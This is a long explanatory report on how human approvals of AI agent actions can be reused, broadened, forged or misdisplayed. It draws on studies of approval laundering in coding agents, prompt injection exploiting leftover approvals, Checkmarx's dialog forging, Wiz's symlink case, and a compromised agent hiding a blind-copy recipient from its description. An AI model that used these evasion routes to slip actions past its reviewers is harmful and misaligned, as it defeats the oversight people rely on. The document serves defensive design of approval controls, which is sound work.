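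The requester and task matter even when the action hasn't changed. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested an approval token for Claude Code that covers the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In replays of recorded runs, the token stopped every case of a subagent (an agent given part of a task by another agent) using a different agent's approval. It also stopped reuse in a different session, though Wang constructed that case rather than capturing it in real use. Comparing these fields can't detect the side effects of an unchanged command, such as a script it starts.

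The "used" mark in step 5 should be kept in the approval store, outside the saved run, so that restoring the run doesn't erase it. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, restoring an earlier copy of a run let the same approval take effect twice, because the copy predated the mark.

The service can also avoid accepting the arguments a second time. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway stores the complete call when it requests approval. The agent then only has to send the approval identifier, and the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent also sends arguments and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses. A company building its own payment service should probably choose this design, because it gives the agent no later chance to supply a different payment. The service still has to protect the stored call and apply the other checks.

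### Comparing actions or forbidding changes

Kumar's results support two fixes: comparing the action with the approved one just before it runs, and preventing changes while it is pending. Preventing changes was enough in the LangGraph test because the requester had no need to edit the pending payment and the policy could block the only way to edit it. It would not have helped with the OpenClaw fault, because nobody had changed the command after the review.

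To forbid changes to a pending action, a company has to find everyone and everything that can write to it, including other agents, retry code, database jobs and scripts that convert old records during an upgrade. Kodathala and colleagues sent five mismatched confirmations through the normal interface of Google's ADK 2.12.0, and it rejected all five. But someone with write access to its session store could still change the arguments, so locking the interface alone would not be enough.

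Some workflows also need to allow changes to pending actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, lets a reviewer edit an action's parameters before approving it. If the manager reduces 20 units to 18, the harness has to recalculate the digest after her edit and store the 18-unit payment as the approved one. If the clerk makes the same change after she approves, the payment needs a new approval, even if the clerk has a good reason, because the manager hasn't reviewed the change.

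Comparing the call with the approval record handles these cases without a complete list of what can change the call. This check is enough by itself if the record contains the complete action, nothing can change the call after the comparison, and the agent and requester can't write to the record. Its main drawback is extra approvals. A requester who keeps editing pending payments can't get an unapproved payment through, but can still stop the approved one from going out and waste the manager's time. Blocking the edits prevents this.

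It makes sense to use both for payments. The comparison should come first because it also catches changes made through routes that the company hasn't found. Forbidding changes without the comparison is more defensible for tasks like moving invoices between folders, where the pending action is simple, the reviewer can see all of it, and an error is easy to reverse.

### When another agent makes the request

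Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent ask another to do a piece of work, called a Task. For example, a purchasing agent could ask the payments agent to pay an invoice. The payments agent can pause the Task in a state that means it needs authorisation, and the authorisation request can pass back through a chain of agents until it reaches the manager.

Earlier text of the specification advised agents to keep accepting messages about a paused Task. It also let an agent continue as soon as it received a credential, without another message from the client. Both rules are reasonable, but together they allow a binding failure. The purchasing agent could send a new amount while the manager was reviewing the old one, and a carelessly built payments agent might then pay the new amount under her approval of the old one. Kumar does not call this a vulnerability in A2A itself, because the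 payments agent's developers decide which amount it uses and whether it compares that amount with the approved one.

A2A's contributors have since added section 7.6.4 to the working draft to clarify who is responsible. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, quotes the new text. Under this section, entering the authorisation-required state does not authorise any operation, and an agent must not assume that a credential it obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same Task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension provides for this. Version 1.0.1 was still the latest release when Kumar's review ended on September 10, 2026.

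The draft leaves it to implementers to decide what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. This is hard because an A2A message has no standard field that names the requested operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. A message such as "please settle the invoice we discussed" contains no amount or account number to check the payment against. The payments agent should therefore turn the message into a complete structured payment before it asks the manager, and bind her approval to that payment and to the Task's identifier.

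An extension could let the purchasing agent declare the operation in a structured field. AGNTCY warns that the payments agent should use the declaration only to narrow the caller's existing permissions. If the payments agent treated the declaration as proof of permission, a caller could gain authority by claiming it. AGNTCY also outlines a credential that would contain the Task identifier, the permitted action, the resource and a short lifetime, but its identity service does not issue one yet.

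A related draft standard, IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), would let the system that holds a resource, such as a bank account, require approval for one specific operation. An authorisation server would obtain the approval and issue an access token for that operation. The bank could then use the token to reject a transfer of 2,000 units when the approval was for 20, even if the payments agent had not compared the two amounts.

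## Limiting what an approval covers and how long it lasts

An approval that releases one exact payment, once, within half an hour is the safest kind, but it also takes the most work. If the payments agent handles 40 invoices a day, the manager has to answer 40 requests. She will soon want to approve something broader, such as every payment to the landlord or to a supplier she knows.

A company can broaden an approval in four ways. The approval can cover a pattern of calls instead of one call, last beyond the session in which the manager gave it, extend to the agent's subagents, or cover everything a command triggers as well as the command itself. Each of these reduces the number of requests she has to review but can also allow actions she never considered.

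### One call or a pattern

Approving a pattern lets one approval cover many similar calls. If the manager approves transfers of up to 900 units to the landlord, the agent can pay the rent every month without asking again. But the pattern may also match calls she would have refused.

In an extreme case, PraisonAI stored approvals by tool name alone (CVE-2026-56074). Because this rule ignores a call's arguments, approving 20 units to a known supplier would also approve 2,000 units to a stranger. To fix this, the cache has to store either the exact arguments or explicit limits on them, and the harness has to request approval again when a call falls outside what was approved.

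Other agents vary widely in what they remember about approvals. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed how eight coding agents store approvals and match them to later actions. Four keep rules that let later actions through without a new request. The researchers built up approvals from ordinary tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, then counted how many new actions that would normally need approval were let through by the old approvals.

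| Agent | What it remembers after an approval | Share of new actions let through after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The root of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening part of the command and its arguments | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, while Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. Codex and OpenCode had almost the same final percentage even though OpenCode's rule is stricter, so exposure also depends on how closely new tasks resemble earlier ones.

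The same researchers tested whether these leftover approvals help an attacker. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, and a software layer that imitated different approval rules. After 64 harmless tasks, attacks on an agent running GPT-4.1 succeeded in 27.9% of cases when each approval covered a whole tool, 8.8% when it covered a limited group of resources, and 2.9% when it covered one exact resource. Without any earlier approvals the rate was zero, but only because the researchers counted a new approval request as stopping the attack. Asking again would help less if the manager accepted requests without reading them.

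The earlier approvals had little effect on how often GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action, which it did in 36.8% of cases with no history and 40.8% after 64 tasks. But the share of those attempts that ran without a new approval request rose from zero to 99.5%. Success rates also depend heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a harmful action only once at each history length, and none of its attempts succeeded.

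Attacks still succeeded under exact matching because a later, malicious task can use the same resource as an earlier, harmless one. Tying each approval to the task in which the user gave it reduced the attack success rate to zero for every model. But the agent must then ask again when the next task needs the same legitimate action, which is the inconvenience the pattern was meant to remove.

For the payments agent, a reasonable compromise is a pattern that limits every field that affects the payment: the landlord's account number, the source account, the currency and the maximum amount.

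### One session or several

If approvals last beyond one session, the manager doesn't have to answer the same question every morning. A scheduled agent may depend on lasting approvals because it runs when nobody is there to answer. The risk is that an old approval still applies after something has changed between sessions.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a fault of this kind, CVE-2025-54136, nicknamed MCPoison. Cursor asked the user to approve an MCP configuration, which contains the command that starts an MCP server, but the approval remained valid after the configuration changed. After a colleague approved a harmless command, someone with write access to the shared project could therefore replace it with a malicious one. An editor can prevent this by storing a digest of the configuration with the approval and asking again when the digest changes.

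A configuration digest doesn't help when something the approved text refers to changes but the text itself doesn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose with 55 Terminal-Bench cases. They kept the approved command the same but changed its environment, such as the program behind its name or a package it depended on. They ran each case five times with approvals from earlier harmless work and five times without. The earlier approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average.

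The agents with broader matching did worse. Old approvals helped attacks on Goose in four of the five kinds of change and on Gemini CLI in three, but had a limited effect on Codex. The largest increases, 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, came when the command read a file whose contents had changed. These figures are weak evidence because only two of the 55 cases were of this kind.

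According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, saved approvals also contributed to a real-world flaw in Gemini CLI that let attackers run code remotely, because the tool kept approvals in force across different project folders. The researchers recommend that the harness store the facts that an approval depended on and ask again when one of them changes. They leave open which facts a harness would need to store for many different tools.

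The list is short for a known task such as the month-end script that pays the company's recurring bills. If the manager approves "run the month-end script" in January, the approval record should include a digest of the script and a digest of the list of payees it reads. When someone adds a payee in March, the second digest changes and the harness prompts her for approval again. If the record held only the script's name, the script would pay the new payee under her January approval.

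### One agent or its subagents

The payments agent might hand some of its work to a subagent. If the subagent can use the payments agent's approvals, the work continues without another request to the manager. But the subagent may run on a different model, follow different instructions and read different text, some of it hostile, and the manager may not know the subagent exists.

Wang measured this in Claude Code, along with five other ways in which the executed action can differ from the approved one, and calls all six "approval laundering". Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task with no hostile instructions, in an environment Wang had built with one trap.

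| Wang's class | What Wang counted | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that its approval did not mention | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved commit included an unreviewed edit | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A saved rule, standing in for an earlier session's approval, still worked | 20 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | A shell command reached the network when the approval covered only a web-fetching tool | 0 of 19 |
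| Tool, same name | A different program ran under the name of an approved one | 20 of 20 |
| Delegation | A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| Semantic | The description meant for the reviewer did not name the file that the command touched | 2 of 20 |

The study is a working draft from September 2026 and covers one version of one product, Claude Code 2.1.197. Because Wang built the traps, the rates show whether Claude Code checks for each problem, not how often the problem comes up in ordinary work. Wang wrote the approvals into the settings file beforehand, so no person approved anything during the runs. The runs were not fully independent, because each loaded a summary of an earlier session. Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex CLI but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode.

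The delegation result also depends on Wang's choice of rule, which is that an approval covers only the agent that received it unless the settings extend it to others. Some users may expect subagents to inherit approvals and would consider the 18 of 19 result normal behavior. Claude Code records which agent makes a call but doesn't check whether that agent received the approval, so a company that wants the stricter rule has to add the check.

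Wang's Approval Token adds it. The token is a short value calculated from seven fields:

token = HMAC-SHA256 with a secret key (person, agent, session, tool, SHA-256 of arguments, scope, expiry)

An HMAC is a digest that only someone with the secret key can calculate, so someone who edits a stored approval cannot produce a valid token for it without the key. If the approval covers a pattern, the token is calculated from the pattern's text instead of the exact arguments, which aren't known yet. Before each tool call, a guard program finds the approved pattern that fits the call, calculates the token for the current agent and session, and looks for an unexpired match among the stored tokens. A subagent has its own identifier, which produces a different token, so the guard refuses its call.

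Wang applied the guard to 118 recorded runs. It stopped all the delegation and temporal cases, but only one of the 9 argument cases and none of the 20 scope cases. In that one argument case, the agent had attached a harmless second command to the approved one, and Claude Code's own matching had accepted the combination. Wang did not replay the runs in which a different program used an approved name, but the token would probably miss those too, because none of its seven fields identifies the program that runs.

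The guard also refused the calls in six live runs, three with a subagent and three with a changed session, and none of those runs finished its task. In the subagent runs, the prompt had told the main agent not to run the command itself, which left no other way to finish the task. Wang did not test whether the token can allow a legitimate handover and still refuse an illegitimate one. A company would need to know this before using the token. A sensible arrangement is to issue the subagent its own token at the handover, with a narrower scope than the main agent's.

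Another weakness was that Wang's prototype kept the secret key in a file that the agent's operating-system account could read, so a compromised agent might have found the key and forged tokens. For payments, the key should be in the payment service, which the agent can call but can't read.

### The named command or everything it sets off

Software developers routinely approve a command without knowing everything it will do. Installing a package, for example, can start other programs and write thousands of files, and nobody wants to approve each one. A command can therefore do something the developer would have refused, even though its text is exactly what she approved.

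Wang's commit scenario is the clearest example. A commit saves a set of changes to a project's history, and Git, the program that keeps the history, can run a script called a hook before each commit. The agent had approval for one exact commit command, but the project's hook added every changed file to the commit, including a notes file with an edit unrelated to the task. The unreviewed edit went into the project's history in 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%).

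The other 11 runs don't show that the approval check worked. In ten of them, the agent tried to commit only the file it had worked on, and Claude Code refused because the command didn't match the approved text. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. Every commit that went through contained the unreviewed edit, and the check blocked the more careful command. The 45% therefore mostly measures how often the agent used the approved wording.

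The token could not help because all seven fields were correct. Checking whether the hook had changed since the approval would not have helped either, because the hook was already there when the approval took effect. Wang concludes that before the user approves the command, a person or program has to work out what the existing hooks and scripts will do. The draft doesn't test a way to do this.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did test one in *Agent Approval Laundering*. They use Wang's term for a narrower problem, in which an approval record names the command correctly but omits some of its effects. Their records classify effects into six kinds: starting a process, changing a file, changing persistent environment settings, using the network, using a container (an isolated environment for running software) and using an MCP tool.

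Researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. In 40 of them, the stated effects left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. The number fell to 17 when the researchers added general knowledge about each command, such as that installing packages writes files. It fell to 13 when they also used the project's configuration files and scripts, which were available before the decision.

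Two of their cases show what each step adds. In Vite, a public software project, the agent asked to install the project's packages. The record listed a process, but the installation also ran a follow-up script and changed files. Anyone who knows how package installation works could predict the file changes from the command alone. In another project, the agent called a documentation tool through MCP, and the record listed only the MCP call. The call also used the network because the tool was on a remote server, which was clear from a 123-byte configuration file but not from the command.

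The figure of 40 in 111 depends on which records the researchers chose to include, so it does not estimate how often approval records are incomplete. Test projects that the researchers built supplied 60 of the records and 30 of the 40 gaps. Another 40 records came from a control experiment that checked whether the recording method itself produced gaps, and it found none. The remaining 11 came from public projects, and 10 of those had gaps, but the researchers had selected projects with the kinds of script and configuration that cause them. General knowledge of the commands resolved the gaps in 8 of those 10 records, and the configuration files resolved the other 2.

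### Why identical records are not enough

Incomplete records also limit any automatic policy that relies on them. Suppose the company lets the payments agent run a monthly report without asking if the report only reads the ledger, but requires the manager's approval if the report sends data outside the company. In May, the report script only reads the ledger. In June, someone adds a line that emails the results to an outside accountant. The approval record is "run the monthly report" in both months, so it gives the policy no basis for requiring approval in June but not in May.

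The correct decision is to allow the report in May and ask the manager in June. A policy based only on the record has the same input in both months, so it makes the same decision and is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the policy allows the report with probability p, it is right with probability p in May and 1 − p in June. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 1. Zhang, Xia and colleagues prove the general result, which holds however sophisticated the policy is.

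The company can solve this by giving the policy more information, such as a digest of the report script or a list of the effects it will have. Otherwise it has to treat both months as the riskier case and either ask every time, refuse to run the report, or run it without network access. Blocking the network works well for a report that should never need it, but would break the June version even if the manager is happy for the accountant to have the data.

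To supply the missing information, the researchers wrote a program that reads a project's scripts and configuration and predicts a command's effects before anyone approves it. They finalized the program and its predictions before running commands in 18 public projects that they had not used to develop it. One run failed during setup, which left 17.

| | Command alone | With predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
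| Effects that occurred and were in the prediction (average per run) | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| Predicted effects that occurred (average per run) | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Runs with a completely correct prediction | 9 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Effects missing from the approval records | 10 | 3 |

The predictions made the records more complete but did little to identify which commands needed a person's attention. The researchers' policy requested an extra approval whenever the program found an added effect, a triggered script or a warning, which happened in 17 of the 18 cases. Nine of the 18 were deliberately low-risk or negative examples, and the policy requested extra approval for eight of them. The command ran in 17 cases, and in 9 of those the policy requested extra approval even though the command had no kind of effect beyond those already listed in the command-only record.

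The six kinds of effect are also too coarse for some decisions. A record that lists only "network" would not distinguish a payment to the landlord from a payment to a thief. "File" would not have been enough in Wang's commit scenario either, because any commit changes files and the problem was which ones. A record for a payment or a commit must include the particular account or files. The researchers suggest showing the reviewer the source of each prediction, which could at least have pointed her to the hook in the commit scenario.

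### When an approval should end

An expiry time limits how long an agent can misuse an approval, but not how much harm it can do in that time. If the manager approves transfers to the landlord of up to 900 units each and the approval expires after 30 days, the agent could still make hundreds of transfers in the first hour. If the approval can be used only three times, the agent can transfer at most 2,700 units. A standing approval for payments should have a limit on each amount, a limit on the number of payments and an expiry date.

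An approval can also stop making sense before it expires if the agent or its work changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when an approval should survive such changes. In their design, the person who grants authority starts by setting a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the grant can ever allow, and listing the changes the grant may survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the next action it would have covered.

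Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time and can grow if the agent meets conditions set in advance. The rule is:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ keeps only the effects in both sets. Suppose the ceiling allows payments of up to 900 units to the landlord and two named suppliers, and the agent starts with a working limit of 300. After three months without errors, the company might raise the working limit to 900. If the agent then proposes payments to a third supplier, the rule removes them, however good the agent's record is. A good record is useful evidence of reliability, but the agent helps to produce it, so a good record shouldn't be able to raise the ceiling.

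Zhang and Zhang prove that no effect can exceed the ceiling if three conditions hold: a monitor that the agent can't alter checks every protected effect, any authority passed to a subagent stays within the ceiling, and each request describes everything the action will do. Wang's commit scenario breaks the last condition because the commit command did not mention the extra file, so the guarantee depends on how completely requests describe their effects. Zhang and Zhang report no measurements, so it's unclear how often the design would interrupt useful work.

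The paper lists six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. The table applies them to the payments agent, adds the manager's departure, and distinguishes a standing approval from an approval of one exact payment. The responses in the table are suggestions for this example.

| Change | Standing approval for the rent | Approval of one exact payment |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new standing instructions | Pause until the company has tested the new version | Keep, because the payment is already fixed |
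| New or altered payment tool | Pause and check what the tool now does | Ask again, because the same arguments may have a different effect |
| A subagent takes over | Issue a narrower approval that names the subagent | Ask again |
| The task moves from preparing payments to sending them | Use only if the approval names sending | Keep, because the manager approved the transfer itself |
| Text from an email enters the agent's memory | Review before large payments | Keep if the payment is unchanged |
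| The approval rules, logs or other safeguards change | Stop until someone outside the agent's control confirms the change | Stop until someone outside the agent's control confirms the change |
| The manager loses her authority | Withdraw unless someone else with authority also granted it | Ask her replacement |

The move from preparing to sending is easy to miss because the model, instructions and tools can all stay the same while the next action becomes much harder to reverse. A harness that checks only for new tools would miss it. One that cancels every approval after any change would catch everything, but it would also reject harmless updates, and the manager would again spend all day answering requests.

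### Revoking authority that someone has passed on

Suppose the company authorises the manager to approve rent payments, and she passes that authority to the payments agent. When she leaves, the company revokes her authority. The agent can still pay the rent only if someone else had also authorised it.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, use a pair of cases like this to show why a list of current permissions is not enough:

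| | Grants | Before she leaves | After the company revokes her authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Company to manager, manager to agent | Both can act | The agent must stop |
| Case B | The same two, and company to agent directly | Both can act | The agent may continue |

Before the manager leaves, the permission lists are identical, so a system that stores only those lists can't tell the cases apart afterwards. It will either stop an agent that still has authority or let one continue without any. To decide correctly, it has to record who granted what to whom.

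The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of people and agents. Choi and colleagues construct a chain of N people and agents below the company itself, in which each one receives authority from the one before. They show that N(N − 1)/2 additional grants can each be present or absent without changing who has access today. With 10 people and agents, that is 45 grants and 2⁴⁵ possible histories, all with the same current permissions. Each grant can change the outcome of some later revocation, so the system needs at least 45 bits beyond the permission list.

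A database can easily store 45 bits, or 45 full records, but a language model working from a summary of past events can't recover a grant that the summary left out. In a test of four open-weight models on 16 pairs of cases like the one above, a pair counted as correct only if the model got both cases right. With an extract of the events limited to 256 tokens, each model got between 0 and 2 pairs right. When the models also received the correct current decision from a trusted record, each got 15 or 16 right. The harness should therefore look up the agent's authority in the record of grants and never rely on the agent's recollection of it.

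The company also has to decide what happens to the manager's grants if she comes back. Under one set of rules that the researchers analyse, revoking her authority leaves her grants stored but inactive, and they take effect again if she regains it. Under another, the system deletes them. Deletion is safer for payments, because if she returns a year later in a different role, an old permission for the payments agent should not start working again without review.

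If only one person could grant each permission, the records would be simpler, and revoking that person's authority would always end the permission. But this would remove the backup in Case B, so the rent would go unpaid until someone approved it again. A company might accept that for supplier payments, where a day's delay does little harm, and keep two independent grants for the few payments that have to go out on time.

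## Giving the reviewer what is needed to decide

An approval record can match the executed payment in every field even when the decision to approve it was bad. The manager's screen may have described the payment incorrectly, or described it accurately but left out something the agent did several steps earlier. Or she may have approved the request out of habit, without reading it. Binding and expiry don't help in any of these cases, because they don't check whether her decision was sound.

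### When the screen misdescribes the action

*Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published by the security company Checkmarx in September 2025, shows how a stranger's text can end up in an approval dialog. Researchers asked Claude Code to handle a bug report that anyone could have written. Hostile text in the report led the agent to propose a command with a harmful part followed by a long, harmless-looking passage. The passage filled the terminal window and pushed the harmful part off the top, so the developer saw only a plausible account of security work above the approval prompt.

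Anyone who scrolled up could still see the harmful part. Checkmarx reports that every developer in its tests approved the command, but doesn't say how many there were. Its follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, points out that an attacker can also put harmless text before the harmful part, so glancing at the top isn't reliable either. The attacker can even falsify the one-line summary that Claude Code attaches to a command. In Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the researchers got a dialog to display inserted text as formatting, but only after the user had answered, so the formatting couldn't affect the decision.

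Neither vendor accepted that the reported behaviour was a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that users are responsible for reading the whole prompt, including the part they have to scroll up to see. Microsoft closed its case in November 2025 without a fix. It said the behaviour required the user to take several unusual steps and did not reproduce reliably, though it asked its engineers to look at making the behaviour clearer.

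*GhostApproval*, a report that the security company Wiz published on July 8, 2026, describes a case in which the dialog entirely omitted the fact the reviewer needed. The fault involves symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to other files. When a program writes to a link, it changes the file the link points to. Wiz tested coding assistants on a project containing a link that had the name of an ordinary settings file but pointed outside the project, for example to the file that controls who can log in to the developer's computer.

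| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Fixed in May |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
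| Augment | No dialog | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

A more accurate dialog would have been enough for only the first three products. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before requesting approval, and Augment never requested it, so those products first needed an approval step before the write. In Claude Code, the model had correctly identified the real target in its reasoning, but the harness left it out of the approval prompt shown to the developer.

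Anthropic argued that the developer had confirmed that she trusted the folder and then accepted the edit. Wiz countered that consent means little when the dialog names the wrong file. Anthropic's position is easier to defend against Checkmarx's report than against Wiz's. In the case Checkmarx reported, scrolling up would have revealed the harmful command, though doing so is tedious. Scrolling wouldn't have helped in Wiz's case because the dialog didn't show where the link pointed. Trusting a project's folder also doesn't mean agreeing to changes outside it.

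The two companies also disagree about when the warning shipped. Wiz found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later versions resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz that this warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and doesn't explain the discrepancy in its report. Companies that rely on the warning should test it on their installed version.

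### Building the request from trusted records

The fix is to generate the approval request from the action that will run, using code the agent can't influence. Kodathala and colleagues call this trusted rendering. In their design, a gateway computes everything on the approval card from the structured call, except one box marked as the agent's untrusted explanation. Two different actions must also never produce the same card, which rules out faults like OpenClaw's incomplete command display.

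In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent, which has been compromised, adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and omits it from its otherwise accurate description of the email. If the approval card shows only that description, it matches the user's request. A card built from the tool call shows both recipients and the recipient count.

Fifteen language models acted as automatic approvers and judged both versions. All 15 accepted the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted card. Across all attacks in this test, the trusted card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. No people took part, so the result shows that the card contains the information needed for a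 good decision, but not that a busy manager would notice it.

The trusted code has to work out what each field refers to before it displays the request. Copying the call's fields onto the card would not have prevented GhostApproval, because the call named the link rather than the real file. Wiz recommends resolving links before displaying the request and giving a prominent warning when the real file is outside the project. For a payment, the approval record already contains the supplier's account number, so the card only has to show it. Checkmarx recommends separating a command from its arguments, limiting the length of dialogs, and writing any summary only after the rest of the dialog is complete.

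Agents that operate a web browser have a similar problem with labels. The owner of a web page chooses the labels on its buttons, and a button labelled "Continue" may submit an order. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on approving browser actions, warns that a confirmation based on such a label repeats the attacker's framing.

Sometimes trusted code can't establish everything an action will do, for instance when a script downloads further instructions as it runs. A paper by Weng, which Wang summarises, proposes a standard called consent integrity for such cases. The dialog must show every security-relevant fact an analysis program can reliably extract, and must mark as uninspectable or high-risk anything the program can't classify. A card for the month-end script could then list the payees and amounts the program finds, with a warning about one component it couldn't read.

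This guarantee is only as useful as the analysis program. A very weak program could meet the standard by marking almost everything as uninspectable, and the manager would soon learn to ignore the warning.

### When the important fact lies in an earlier step

Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and email the totals, but not the individual rows, to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing hostile instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

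Everything on the approval card is correct. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is the file that will go out. Even if the harness bound the approval to that exact file and recipient, the auditor would still receive the rows the user said not to send. To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the attachment with the step that created it and with the restriction at the start of the task.

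*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. The user's original restriction appears at the top, word for word. Below it are the exact pending action and the history of the file, both taken from a trusted monitor's records instead of the agent's account. Just above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

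The statement doesn't identify the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction. She may also need to open the recorded steps. The agent has to add up raw invoice rows to make a proper file of totals too, so the statement alone might not distinguish that file from the forbidden one. The recorded step distinguishes them because it shows that the agent selected the raw rows.

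Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, giving 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
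| Description and exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The above, the original restriction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the effect of organising those facts around the consequence. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may be no better than a complete log at preventing unsafe approvals. There is somewhat stronger evidence that it saves time, about five seconds per decision.

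Neither screen worked especially well when the violation depended on how several steps were connected. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for these cases and that a diagram of the file's history might help.

The ledger also led people to refuse more legitimate requests than the short description did, which matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the rates in the study still apply. With the short description, reviewers would approve about 5.5 harmful requests and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve about 2.4 and refuse about 140. Reviewers using the ledger would therefore stop about three more harmful requests but wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. That trade is worthwhile for payments to new accounts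 but not for moving invoices between folders.

The rates would probably change in practice, because people who see a harmful request once a month are less alert than volunteers who see one in every two requests. The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. A reviewer who learns to trust the statements may stop checking the steps behind them, and nobody has tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

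### Approving out of habit

A person who answers dozens of requests a day, almost all of them harmless, has little reason to study the next one, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. The figure for plans is suggestive, but people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because it is dangerous.

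In a more direct experiment by Anthropic, an outside research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

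Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, they refused few commands from the start, so fatigue only partly explains the low refusal rate. Many testers may have expected every command in the exercise to be safe, or may not have understood the command they saw.

Users also avoid prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a sizable minority of its staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

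An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately, as Microsoft's testers did by sending reviewers repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure request limits in seven products, and none limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway limits the rate of requests, merges duplicates, and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver, so limiting requests helps only if the reviewer considers the remaining ones properly.

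### Asking less often

Asking about every action lets a person stop any of them, but it produces the habit that Anthropic measured. Giving each request proper attention also takes a lot of time. At the ledger's median of 33 seconds, the manager would spend about 22 minutes a day on the payments agent's 40 invoices, and a coding agent can produce hundreds of actions in the same period.

The alternative is to ask the reviewer only about consequential actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own rule for Codex, its coding agent, under which everyday low-risk actions proceed and higher-risk ones stop for review. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can use the network, and it needs approval only for actions that would cross those limits.

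Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user, but with an automatic reviewer only 3 did. These proportions depend on the work and on how an operator sets up the sandbox.

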